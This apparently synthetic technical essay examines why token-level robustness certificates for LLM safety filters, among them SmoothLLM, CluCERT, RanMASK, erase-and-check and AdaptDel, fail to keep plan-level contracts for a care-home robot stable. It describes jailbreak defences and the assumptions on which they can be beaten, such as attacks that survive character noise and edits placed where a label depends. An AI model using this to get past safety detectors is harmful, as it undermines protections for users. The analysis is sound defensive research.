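# Semantic distance between LLM agent behaviours: why token-level robustness certificates do not keep plan-level contracts stable

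## What is being claimed, and what do certificate, plan and contract mean?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads a request, decides what to do and acts through tools, for example by sending an email, querying a database or moving a robot. Two research traditions offer ways to prove properties of such a system. Machine-learning researchers produce robustness certificates, which are proofs that a model's answer stays the same when someone alters a few pieces of the input text. Engineers of embedded and control software write contracts, which specify what a component must do as long as its surroundings behave as expected. It would be useful if a certificate that small changes to the request do not affect the model's answer also guaranteed that the agent keeps its contract under those changes.

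Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that existing certificates cannot keep plan-level contracts stable. SmoothLLM and CluCERT, for example, randomly alter copies of a prompt and take a vote over the model's answers. Such methods cope with noise in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads, but they "do not capture semantic equivalence at the plan level required for contract stability". A more basic gap, they say, is the lack of a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, which a contract needs if it is to weaken gradually instead of collapsing. Logicians have such measures for time and for numerical signals, but Bensalem and colleagues write that nobody has yet supplied one for the meanings that LLMs handle.

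The paper argues a position and contains no experiments. Its remark about certificates is one sentence long, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The remark is also a little imprecise, because SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in *SMOOTHLLM* (2023), changes characters rather than tokens, and its certificate gives the probability of defeating an assumed type of attack, not a radius within which no attack can succeed. The claim could still be true, but that depends on how its terms are defined.

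The remark is part of a larger proposal by Bensalem and colleagues for three separately certified layers around an agent's plan. The first checks the plan against the user's intent and the applicable policies, the second checks whether the agent may act in its current surroundings, and the third supervises the physical motion. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, so if the top contract fails, the lower ones fail too.

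### A robot with three rooms to visit

Their running example is a service robot in an elderly-care home that uses an LLM to plan. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check each resident's hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

The model reads this as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Its output is a plan, meaning the actions the robot intends to take, with their arguments (which room, what time, which object), their order and the conditions attached to them. Bensalem and colleagues describe the plan only as a series of visits, assessments and conditional deliveries. If the rest period ends at 14:00, a plan that does the job might run like this:

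1. At 14:05, go to Room 12 and check the resident. If the resident needs water, fetch some and hand it over.
2. At 14:20, do the same in Room 15.
3. At 14:35, do the same in Room 18.

A trace is the record of one run, made up of the actions the robot took and the observations it received. Each of the three residents may or may not need water, so this plan can lead to eight different traces even when nothing goes wrong, from three visits without a delivery to three visits with one each. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, similarly define a software agent's trace as the ordered sequence of its actions at the tool interface, with the result of each tool call added when it returns. In formal logic, a trace is a more abstract sequence of states, where a state is the set of statements that are true at one moment, such as "the robot is in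 Room 15" or "the resident of Room 15 needs water". "Behaviour" covers both plans and traces when the question is whether a specification accepts them.

### The contract

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes a component's environment, and the guarantee G describes what the component must do there. On the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) repeats, a component implements the contract if it satisfies G whenever its environment satisfies A. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a refund agent. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent pays out only within the authorised limit.

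For the care robot, a contract on the plan could read:

- Assumption: an authorised caregiver issued the request, in a wording that belongs to the set on which the operators tested the planner.
- Guarantee: the plan enters only rooms to which this caregiver may send the robot, and none of them during rest hours. It visits all three rooms before 15:00, delivers water exactly where the check finds a need, and breaks no house policy.

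Most of this follows Bensalem and colleagues, whose top layer rejects a plan that leaves out the conditional water delivery, enters a room during rest hours without the caregiver's override, or crosses a bathroom with the cameras running. The clause about tested wordings is an addition. Their assumption for this layer covers only authorisation, so a reworded request from the same caregiver does not violate it. The planner must still meet the guarantee in full, and is in breach if the new wording makes it fail. But they also want to treat mismatches between wording and meaning as limited violations of an assumption, which makes sense only if some assumption covers wording.

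Engineers usually write guarantees of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. The rule about water in Room 15 becomes □(need₁₅ → ◇water₁₅), which means that at every moment (□), if the resident needs water, the robot delivers it at that moment or some later one (◇). Because an LLM picks its tokens partly at random, Bensalem and colleagues attach a probability p to each contract. This is the share of executions satisfying the assumption that also satisfy the guarantee. They use 0.95 as an illustrative value for the top layer of the care robot.

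### When the assumption fails

Logically, the contract is an implication, A → G. It fails only when the assumption A holds and the guarantee G does not, so it is true whenever A is false.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, showed how badly this can turn out. In one example, a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If a 101st plane arrives, a system that then stops serving all planes still meets its specification. Their smaller example is an arbiter, a component that controls access to a shared resource. It must grant two kinds of request, never both at once, on the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they arrive together even once, the arbiter may ignore every later request. This matters in practice because synthesis tools, which construct a controller automatically from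 its specification, can use this freedom for some other end, such as a smaller circuit. A system can also comply by making the assumption false itself, just as a coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured can keep the promise by injuring a player.

If the caregiver says "look in on" where every tested wording had "visit", that one phrase makes the assumption false. A plan that skips Room 18, wakes the resident of Room 15 and brings nobody any water then satisfies the contract just as well as the good plan above. The 0.95 probability does not rule out such a plan, because it is a share of only the executions in which the assumption holds.

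Contracts written for LLM agents have the same problem. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' monitoring system, a contract's verdict becomes IDLE once its assumption has irreversibly failed, and a later breach of the guarantee no longer counts as a failure of that contract. When the monitor works as a live gate, it blocks the agent at that point. This is much safer than arbitrary behaviour, but a care robot that stops working because a word was replaced with a synonym is of little help to residents.

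Part of the problem is how people write assumptions. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study an arbiter for a bus on a computer chip, with the assumption that the bus is never locked. A single locked moment at the start violates it. A weaker assumption, that the bus always becomes available again eventually, allows for that moment and still permits a controller that meets every original guarantee. Similarly, the care home could add "look in on" to its list of tested wordings. But this repair comes after the violation, and there will always be more phrasings to add. It is also slow, since Georgescu and colleagues' search went through 831 candidate specifications for the arbiter alone. They recommend preparing repairs in advance for failures that someone has foreseen.

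Bloem and colleagues' intuition is that a small violation of the assumption should lead to only small violations of the guarantee. "Contract stability" refers to this property, and the robust contracts that Bensalem and colleagues propose require the same thing with a stated tolerance. Applying it requires a way to measure violations of both the assumption and the guarantee, and Bloem and colleagues call the choice of measures the crux of the matter. For rules that forbid something outright, they suggest counting the time steps in which the system breaks the rule. This would work for a robot that enters bedrooms during rest hours, but not for "look in on", where the departure from the assumption is in the wording and there are no time steps to count.

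### Metrics

A metric is the general mathematical form of such a measure. It assigns to any two objects x and y a number d(x, y), zero or greater, that obeys these rules:

- d(x, x) = 0, and d(x, y) > 0 whenever x and y are different objects.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y never shortens the way.

A pseudometric follows the same rules as a metric, except that two different objects can be at distance zero. This makes it a more natural way to measure distance in meaning, because two wordings of the same order are different texts but should be at distance zero.

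The rules for a metric are easy to satisfy. Setting the distance between any two different plans to 1 satisfies all of them, but it puts a plan that reaches Room 18 a minute late exactly as far from the original as a plan that never brings water. The difficulty that Bensalem and colleagues point to must therefore be finding an "adequate" metric, whose distances track what matters about the behaviour, rather than finding any metric at all. Adequacy is much harder to define than the triangle inequality.

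Georgescu and colleagues also report a missing metric, but theirs would compare specifications rather than plans. When neither of two temporal-logic formulas implies the other, there is no meaningful numerical scale for comparing them, and therefore none for assume-guarantee specifications built from such formulas. Such a scale would help an engineer choose between two repaired contracts, but it would not measure how far a given plan is from an acceptable one.

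### What a certificate leaves open

Token-level certificates use a metric called the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Let w be an input text and f(w) the label that a model gives it, say "harmful" or "harmless". In the definition that Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use in *CluCERT*, a certificate supplies a whole number d, the certified radius, such that f(w′) = f(w) for every text w′ that differs from w in at most d positions. This holds no matter who chose the replacements or how cleverly. The guarantee is strong, but it falls short for the care robot in two ways.

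The gap between edits and meaning arises first, in the request itself. The certificate counts changed positions, while the caregiver cares about what the request asks for. Replacing "18" with "19" changes one word but sends the robot to a different resident. Rewriting the whole order in the style of "Before three o'clock, please look in on the residents of 12, 15 and 18" changes nearly every position but still asks for the same thing. The texts within the certified radius can therefore include orders the caregiver never gave, and they leave out most of the ways a caregiver would naturally rephrase the real one.

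Even a certificate that covered every paraphrase would not guarantee a stable plan, because it fixes only the label f(w). "Harmless" is the right label for the caregiver's request in either wording, whether the planner includes all three conditional deliveries or omits them. A stable label gives a stable plan only where the label determines the behaviour. If "harmful" always makes the agent refuse, for example, there is no plan to vary. But a contract like the care robot's concerns requests that the agent accepts, and many different plans, good and bad, are compatible with the same label.

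Bensalem and colleagues point out that even identical instructions may yield different plans from one call to the next, because the model picks its tokens with some randomness. The Hamming distance between the two requests is then zero, which is inside any certified radius, but the water may still be missing from the second plan.

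## How does a token-level certificate work, and what does it promise?

Most certificates for text are based on randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers. The classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture, and the most common label becomes the answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it barely alters how often each label comes up. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how large a change is guaranteed to leave the answer the same when the noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel's brightness shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for text, because a vocabulary is a list of separate items and not a continuous scale like brightness.

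*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) hides pixels instead of adding noise to them. On the ImageNet photo dataset, its median certificate covers 16 changed pixels, compared with 1 for a rival method that used random noise. Words are as easy to hide as pixels, and RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2021) applies the method to text classifiers. *CertMoE* (2026) still uses this scheme for mixture-of-experts LLMs, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

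### Hiding words and taking a vote

Suppose a classifier f labels requests to the care robot "harmless" or "harmful", and a caregiver sends these twenty words:

> Please visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check each resident's hydration and wellbeing, and bring water if needed.

Smoothing wraps f in a voting procedure g:

1. Pick s of the n positions at random, with every selection equally likely.
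2. Keep the words in those positions and blank out the others.
3. Let f label what is left.
4. Do this many times and return the most frequent label.

For n = 20 and s = 5, one copy could be "visit … 18 … check … wellbeing … water", with blanks in the gaps. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 selections, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. Let p be the share of selections for which f outputs "harmless".

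Now someone replaces d of the words. Apply the same selection to the old text and the new one. If the selection misses every changed position, the two copies are identical and f gives them the same label. For that to happen, all s kept positions must lie among the n − d unchanged ones, which is true of a share C(n−d, s)/C(n, s) of the selections. The label can differ only in the remaining share:

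Δ(d) = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

At worst, f switches its label on all of these copies, so p changes by at most Δ(d). With two labels, "harmless" keeps its majority as long as p − Δ(d) > 1/2. With more labels, the top label may lose up to Δ(d) while another label gains the same amount, so the top label needs a margin of more than 2Δ(d).

For the caregiver's request, C(19, 5) is 11,628 and C(18, 5) is 8,568, which gives Δ(1) = 0.25 and Δ(2) ≈ 0.447. If f labels at least 90% of the copies "harmless", it will still label at least 65% of them "harmless" after one word is replaced, which is a majority. After two replaced words, the guaranteed share drops to about 45%, which is not a majority, so the certified radius is 1.

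The formula does not depend on which words are changed or what replaces them, so the guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within the limit. The formula also caps the radius, no matter how good the classifier is. Since Δ(3) ≈ 0.60, even a classifier that answered "harmless" on every copy would reach a radius of only 2.

Hiding more words raises the cap. With only two of the twenty words visible, Δ(4) is about 0.37, and p = 0.9 gives a radius of 4. But f must then judge the request from two words. *MaskPure* (2024) reports this trade-off for RanMASK on AG News, where a classifier sorts news items by topic. Hiding 40% of the words gave a median radius of 1 with 96.2% accuracy, and hiding 90% gave a median radius of 5 with 91.1% accuracy. Topic is an easy case, because almost any handful of words from a match report shows that it is about sport.

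The certificate applies only to the vote g, so an operator who computes it and then runs the bare model f on incoming requests has no guarantee.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

A computer can go through 15,504 selections, but a text of a hundred words with 25 kept has about 2.4 × 10²³, so the certifier has to estimate p from a random sample of N copies. It usually does this with the Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval's lower end, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which a vote count at least as high as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. The certifier puts this cautious value into the formula in place of p.

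If all N copies agree, the lower end is 0.05^(1/N). Ten unanimous votes give 0.741, and subtracting Δ(1) = 0.25 leaves 0.491. Ten votes are therefore too few to certify the caregiver's request against even one changed word, but eleven unanimous votes are enough. With 1,000 copies, 920 votes for "harmless" are enough to put p above 0.9.

The 95% confidence level means that in at most one run in twenty, random sampling puts the lower bound on p above the true value, and the radius may then be too large. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 copies at this level for CluCERT. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a million copies at 99%. That 99% applies to each prompt separately, so across the 50 prompts tested, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 40%.

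A running system also has to label each new text from a finite number of votes, so it can get the majority label wrong when the vote is close. CluCERT's certification procedure abstains in such cases.

### The limit of the vote, and current figures

Δ(d) assumes the worst case, in which f switches its label on every copy where a changed word is visible. Chen and colleagues show that p alone does not justify a tighter bound. They treat f as a black box, assume only that it produces the observed p, and look for the worst function that fits.

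This search is a version of the knapsack problem. Each altered copy is an item whose weight is its probability given the original text and whose value is its probability given the changed text. To construct the worst classifier, we assign correct answers first to the copies that are common for the original and rare for the changed text, until their weights add up to p. The total value of these copies is the share of correct votes guaranteed to remain after the change.

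In the caregiver's request, two changed words are visible in 44.7% of the copies, and none of these copies can arise from the changed text. A classifier with p = 0.9 might be correct on all of them, which accounts for 0.447 of p and leaves only 0.453 from copies that both texts share. The edit would then flip the vote. However many copies are sampled from the original text, they cannot distinguish this classifier from a more robust one with the same p, so a proof based only on p and this kind of masking cannot certify a radius of 2.

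For the same p and noise level, replacing tokens with random other tokens can give a slightly larger radius than blanking them out, and never gives a smaller one provided the noise is not extreme. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on LLMs acting as safety detectors, using harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The average certified radius for GPT-4o is 2.02 tokens with random token replacement and 2.00 with blanks. For Llama-3-8B it is 1.54 with replacement and 1.82 with blanks, and for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, it is about 1 with either.

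These figures depend on an unusual voting rule. The detector gives each altered copy a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt as harmful if the average is at least 0.000046, or roughly one flagged copy in 22,000. Each token disappears with probability β = 0.1, so all d changed tokens disappear together with probability β^d. If the average was p before the change, it is guaranteed to be at least p − (1 − β^d) afterwards. A single changed token stays visible in 90% of the copies, so even a perfect detector (p = 1) is guaranteed an average of only 0.1, and a majority threshold of 0.5 could not certify even one change. A threshold of 0.000046 allows up to four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 is still above it. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

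They chose the threshold by testing it on harmless prompts from another benchmark, and they say this is not an independent estimate of how often the detector raises false alarms. The certificate guarantees that a harmful prompt stays flagged, but it does not guarantee that the caregiver's harmless request stays unflagged after a change of wording.

The larger figure of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B comes from a setting meant for text appended to a prompt. The system leaves the first ten tokens untouched, adds padding at the end, and applies noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. The radius counts replaced tokens within that noisy region, so it does not mean that the detector withstands any appended text of six tokens. Stronger noise increases the radius to 11.47 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it is infinite, because the noise destroys everything after the tenth token and no edit there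 can affect the result. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can mislead, since a short addition may change what a request means.

They also estimated the largest radius that would make sense. For each harmful request, they marked the smallest set of tokens that would have to be removed for the harmful meaning to disappear. A verdict based on meaning must change once all of those tokens are gone, so its radius is at most one less than their number. This limit averages 2.12, so a radius of 2.02 is already close to it. Longer texts allow a larger radius. When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement and β = 0.25 reached only 6.62. Noise applied equally to all tokens also destroys the ones that carry the meaning.

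In principle, the same mathematics could apply to an LLM's output instead of a detector's score. A judge would mark each output as acceptable or not, and the certificate would bound the share of acceptable outputs. Chen and colleagues describe this option but do not pursue it, because they expect useful certificates of this kind to be hard to obtain.

### Does CluCERT's theorem cover its whole pipeline?

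A larger radius under the same noise requires extra knowledge of the model or an extra assumption. CluCERT tries to get one by making the altered copies easier to read and by discarding those that stray from the original meaning. It works in five stages:

1. An LLM ranks the words of the input by importance, and the system keeps only the top L. Wang and colleagues call this refinement.
2. The system hides a random share of the remaining words.
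3. It fills each gap with a similar word, mostly from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms.
4. It converts the copies into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, groups similar ones into clusters, and keeps the largest cluster.
5. The LLM labels the copies in that cluster, and the most frequent label wins.

The theorem has the same form as before, but with an extra factor γ between 0 and 1, so p changes by at most γ · Δ(d). This factor accounts for the possibility that f keeps its label even when a changed word is visible. A smaller γ gives a larger radius.

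With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same datasets. Most of the gain comes from the stages before clustering, which reach 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05 on their own. Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses an LLM to fill in masked words.

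The proof does not cover the whole pipeline. The first gap is refinement, because Wang and colleagues count the radius on the refined text, while an attacker or a caregiver edits the original. Suppose refinement reduces the caregiver's request to "visit 12 15 18 water". If "Please" becomes "Urgently" in the request, the LLM may rank the new word among the top five and drop "water", which leaves "Urgently visit 12 15 18". Changing that one word changes all five positions of the refined text. A radius of 1 on the refined text therefore does not guarantee that the label survives one changed word in the request.

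The synonym stage breaks a different step of the argument. The proof relies on the two copies being identical whenever the mask hides all the changed words. They are identical if the hidden words are left blank, or if the system fills the gaps using only the visible words. But CluCERT picks a synonym of the hidden word, so the copies can differ even when the mask hides every change. If someone changes "visit" to "avoid", the original's copy might contain "see" in that place and the edited text's copy might contain "shun".

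Wang and colleagues define γ as the highest probability, over all texts, edits and selections, that the label switches when a changed word is visible. For a classifier that always gives the same text the same label, a single switch anywhere makes this probability 1, and the theorem reduces to plain masking. In their calculations, they replace γ with p, assuming that the label f gives a copy is roughly independent of whether the copy shows one of the changed positions, but an attacker who can choose the positions will choose the ones on which the label depends.

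The substitution can increase the radius. With n = 20, s = 5 and p = 0.92, plain masking gives a radius of 1, because 0.92 − 0.447 is below one half. Multiplying 0.447 by 0.92 before subtracting gives 0.508, and the radius becomes 2. This shortcut is older than CluCERT. *MaskPure* takes it from RanMASK, so the median radii of 1 to 5 on AG News also depend on it.

The theorem for clustering assumes that clustering raises the share of the leading label and lowers the others, then puts the new shares into the old formula. The proof does not show that the formula still holds for these shares, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose 520 of 1,000 copies form a cluster that f labels "harmless", and the other 480 form a cluster that it labels "harmful". The system discards the 480 and records a unanimous vote for "harmless". An edit that moves 30 copies from the first cluster to the second makes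 the vote unanimous for "harmful". The selection also undermines the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs independent draws, because whether a copy counts depends on all the other copies.

The theorem's claim that any improvement in the shares strictly increases the radius is too strong, even under its own assumptions. Radii are whole numbers, so a small improvement can leave the radius unchanged. In the example with twenty words and γ = 1, raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 leaves the radius at 1.

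The proof holds only for the masking step, when γ = 1, the system leaves gaps blank or fills them from the visible words alone, and the edits are made to the refined text. CluCERT's radii may still be a fair indication of how stable its answers are in practice, but they are not a proof about the text that a user types.

### SmoothLLM gives a probability, not a radius

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an LLM to produce content it should refuse. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q per cent of the characters in each. It can insert characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite a continuous stretch. The LLM answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as objectionable or acceptable. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that received the majority verdict.

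So the vote determines only whether the answer is acceptable. The text of the answer comes from a single garbled copy, and another copy might have produced a quite different answer. Garbling also makes the LLM less accurate on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters with N = 20 lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids much of this loss by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the result of the vote is "no jailbreak". But the LLM generates that answer separately, so the vote does not cover it.

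Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which the attacker added m_S. The certificate assumes that the added text is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the added characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. From this assumption they calculate the probability that the defence works.

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. SmoothLLM picks M characters of the prompt for replacement. The probability that exactly i of them fall in the attacker's text is

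C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

A replacement drawn from an alphabet of v characters differs from the old character with probability (v − 1)/v. To get α, one takes every i from k upwards, multiplies the probability above by the chance that at least k of the i replacements really differ, and adds up the results. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, and with their version the probabilities do not add up to 1.)

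The defence works if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack:

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

For the prompts tested on Llama 2, m averaged 168 and m_S averaged 95. With these values, v = 100, k = 5 and ten copies, altering 5% of the characters (eight per copy) gives α ≈ 0.50 and a defence success probability (DSP) of about 0.62. Altering 10% (sixteen per copy) raises α to about 0.99, and the defence is almost certain to work. The vote amplifies the tendency of single copies, so adding copies makes the defence worse if α is well below one half.

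The defence success probability covers one attacked prompt, and only if that prompt is k-unstable for the LLM in use. An attack that still works after its characters are changed is not covered, even if it differs from a covered attack by a single letter, so the formula gives no radius. The guarantee also does not apply to a prompt that contains no attack, such as the caregiver's.

Character noise of this kind can give a real radius when applied to a detector. Chen and colleagues obtained an average radius of 3.84 characters for GPT-4o this way, with the same very low alarm threshold as before. Their result applies to the detector's score and does not turn SmoothLLM's own formula into a radius.

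Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks are k-unstable. They used two kinds of attack on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often an attack still succeeded after k of its characters had changed. If the assumption held, the success rate would drop to zero at some k, but it decays gradually. For one attack on Llama 2 with random replacement, the curve 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 fits the data closely and levels off at 1.3%.

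They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. An attack is (k, ε)-unstable if at most a fraction ε of the altered copies with at least k changed characters in the attacker's text still succeed. This multiplies the lower bound for α by 1 − ε and leaves the voting formula unchanged. In their worked case, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve is below 5% from k = 6 onwards, and ten copies are then enough for the defence to succeed with 95% probability.

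The new assumption is much more believable, but it makes the certificate depend on a measurement. Kumarappan and Mehrotra point out that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models, and that a more robust attack needs a larger k. Another problem is that the measured attack success rate is an average over many prompts, while the formula needs the rate for a single prompt. Suppose 19 attacks in 20 fail on every altered copy and the twentieth succeeds on every copy. The average attack success rate is ε = 0.05. If every copy has at least k changed characters, then according to the formula, ten copies are almost certain to defeat an attack. But the twentieth attack succeeds however many copies the defence uses, so the defence's success rate stays at 95%.

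### Added and deleted words

Masking certificates cover only word replacements. If the caregiver adds "today" to the start of the request, every later word shifts by one position, and the Hamming distance no longer applies. Some methods handle added words directly.

Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), provides a guarantee without a vote. It removes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure treats the prompt as harmful. If an attacker has appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original.

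The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's rate on plain harmful requests. That rate is 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. These lower bounds hold for attacker text of any length up to d tokens.

A larger d takes more time and risks more false alarms, because the filter must judge more versions of the prompt. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, the Llama 2 filter still passes 97% of harmless prompts. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure must try every combination of removals. For a prompt of twenty tokens and up to three removals, there are 1,350 shortened versions. With up to six removals, checking one prompt took 28 seconds on average, even with the small filter.

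A majority vote over the same shortened versions would need most of them to be flagged, rather than just one, so it could at best cover additions half as long as the maximum erase length. Erase-and-check doesn't need a majority because it protects only the "harmful" verdict. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want to make a harmless request look harmful. That is reasonable for attackers, but it leaves the caregiver's harmless orders with no certificate against refusal.

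*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) returns to voting, but deletes random tokens instead of blanking them out. Its certificate uses the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Random deletion is enough to cover all three. Suppose each token is deleted with probability 0.9 and someone inserts "today" into a request. "Today" is then deleted 90% of the time, which leaves a randomly shortened copy of the original request. A label with 90% of the original vote therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after one insertion, and it still has a majority after five. A replacement can lower the vote a little more, because the original word has to be deleted from one text and the new word from the other. The same label keeps its majority after up to four replacements.

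Earlier methods of this kind used one deletion rate for every input. Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so AdaptDel adjusts the rate to the length and adapts the proof to match. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only a handful of extra edits, because in a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more replacement can multiply the number of covered texts by several million.

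| Method | What it certifies | Unit | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word masking, as in RanMASK | The majority label of the masked copies, for every replacement of up to d words | Words in fixed positions | A sampled estimate of the vote; no shortcut for γ |
| Smoothed detectors of Chen and colleagues | A harmful prompt stays flagged | Replaced tokens, or characters with character noise | A sampled estimate and a very low alarm threshold |
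| CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues | The majority label within the largest cluster | Words of the refined text | Edits that leave refinement and clustering undisturbed, gaps filled without regard to the hidden word, and γ ≈ p |
| SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues | The probability of defeating one given attack | Characters | The attack is k-unstable |
| Revision by Kumarappan and Mehrotra | A lower bound on the same probability | Characters | The attack is (k, ε)-unstable, with ε measured on similar attacks |
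| Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues | A harmful prompt stays flagged | Added tokens | The filter recognises the original prompt |
| AdaptDel, by Huang and colleagues | The majority label of the shortened copies | Inserted, deleted and replaced tokens | A sampled estimate of the vote |

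## Why do small token edits not match small changes of meaning?

Certificates for text measure a change by counting edits, and the number of edits is a poor guide to meaning. The caregiver's twenty-word request was "Please visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check each resident's hydration and wellbeing, and bring water if needed." Here is a rewording of the same length:

> Before 15:00, visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, see whether everyone is well and hydrated, and take water where needed.

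Both texts call for the same plan, but they match at only four positions ("and" twice, "water" and "needed"), so their Hamming distance is 16. Their edit distance, which allows for shifted words, is still 11.

A radius of two or three is far too small, and no masking certificate could reach the distance needed. The largest radius is possible when each masked copy shows only one word. After d replacements in a twenty-word text, the visible word is a changed one in d/20 of the copies, so even a unanimous vote loses its guaranteed majority when d reaches 10. The radius is therefore at most 9, however good the classifier is.

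Changing one word can require a different plan. Changing a room number does this, and so does replacing "before" with "after", which makes every visit in the original plan too early.

### Two requests one word apart

Let w be the caregiver's request and w′ the same request with "19" instead of "18". The right answers, a(w) and a(w′), are different. Suppose a system g answers w correctly and has a certified radius of 1 there. Then:

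1. g(w) = a(w), because the answer to w is correct.
2. g(w′) = g(w), because w′ is one substitution away from w.
3. So g(w′) = a(w) ≠ a(w′), and g answers w′ wrongly.

The argument does not depend on how the certificate was produced, so a better proof or more computing power cannot help. It applies to both full plans and single verdicts, as long as the right answers differ. For example, if the caregiver may send the robot to Room 18 but not to Room 19, the right verdict changes from "allowed" to "forbidden". If both requests only need the label "harmless", there is no conflict.

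A larger radius can therefore make a system worse. Suppose the home has 30 rooms. Replacing one of the three room numbers with one of the 27 unlisted rooms gives 81 different orders, and a system with radius 1 around the original gets all of them wrong. A radius of 2 also covers the orders with two numbers changed, which adds 3 × 27 × 26 = 2,106 wrong answers. If a system is right everywhere, its radius at w is at most one less than the distance from w to the nearest request with a different right answer, so its radius at the caregiver's list of rooms must be zero.

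The masking vote shows this effect. Each copy leaves only five of the twenty words visible, so the position of "18" or "19" is blank in three-quarters of the copies, and those copies are the same for both requests. If more than 75% of the copies of w vote "allowed", a majority of the copies of w′ must do so too. Such a lopsided vote means that the room number does not affect the system's decision, even though it looks like confidence.

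No useful system can have a positive radius everywhere. Anyone can turn one twenty-word text into any other by changing one word at a time. If every text along the way has a radius of at least 1, the answer never changes, so the system gives the same answer to every twenty-word text. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton et al., 2026) proves a general version for any symmetric distance. If we link every pair of inputs that lie within a chosen threshold of each other, closeness guarantees that a property, such as who receives a payment, stays the same only if that property is constant along every chain of links. When a chain of small steps connects two inputs with different payees, at least one of those steps must change the payee.

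### Too sensitive or too invariant

Researchers first showed in image classifiers that small input changes don't always match small changes of meaning. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks ignore many changes that matter. Altering the class-specific content of almost any image could leave the network's hidden activations unchanged. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss a change of class.

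Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalised this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A model is too sensitive if its label changes when the true label does not, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the true label changes. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. The Hamming distance between requests is misaligned, since the rewording above is 16 words away and the order for Room 19 is only one word away.

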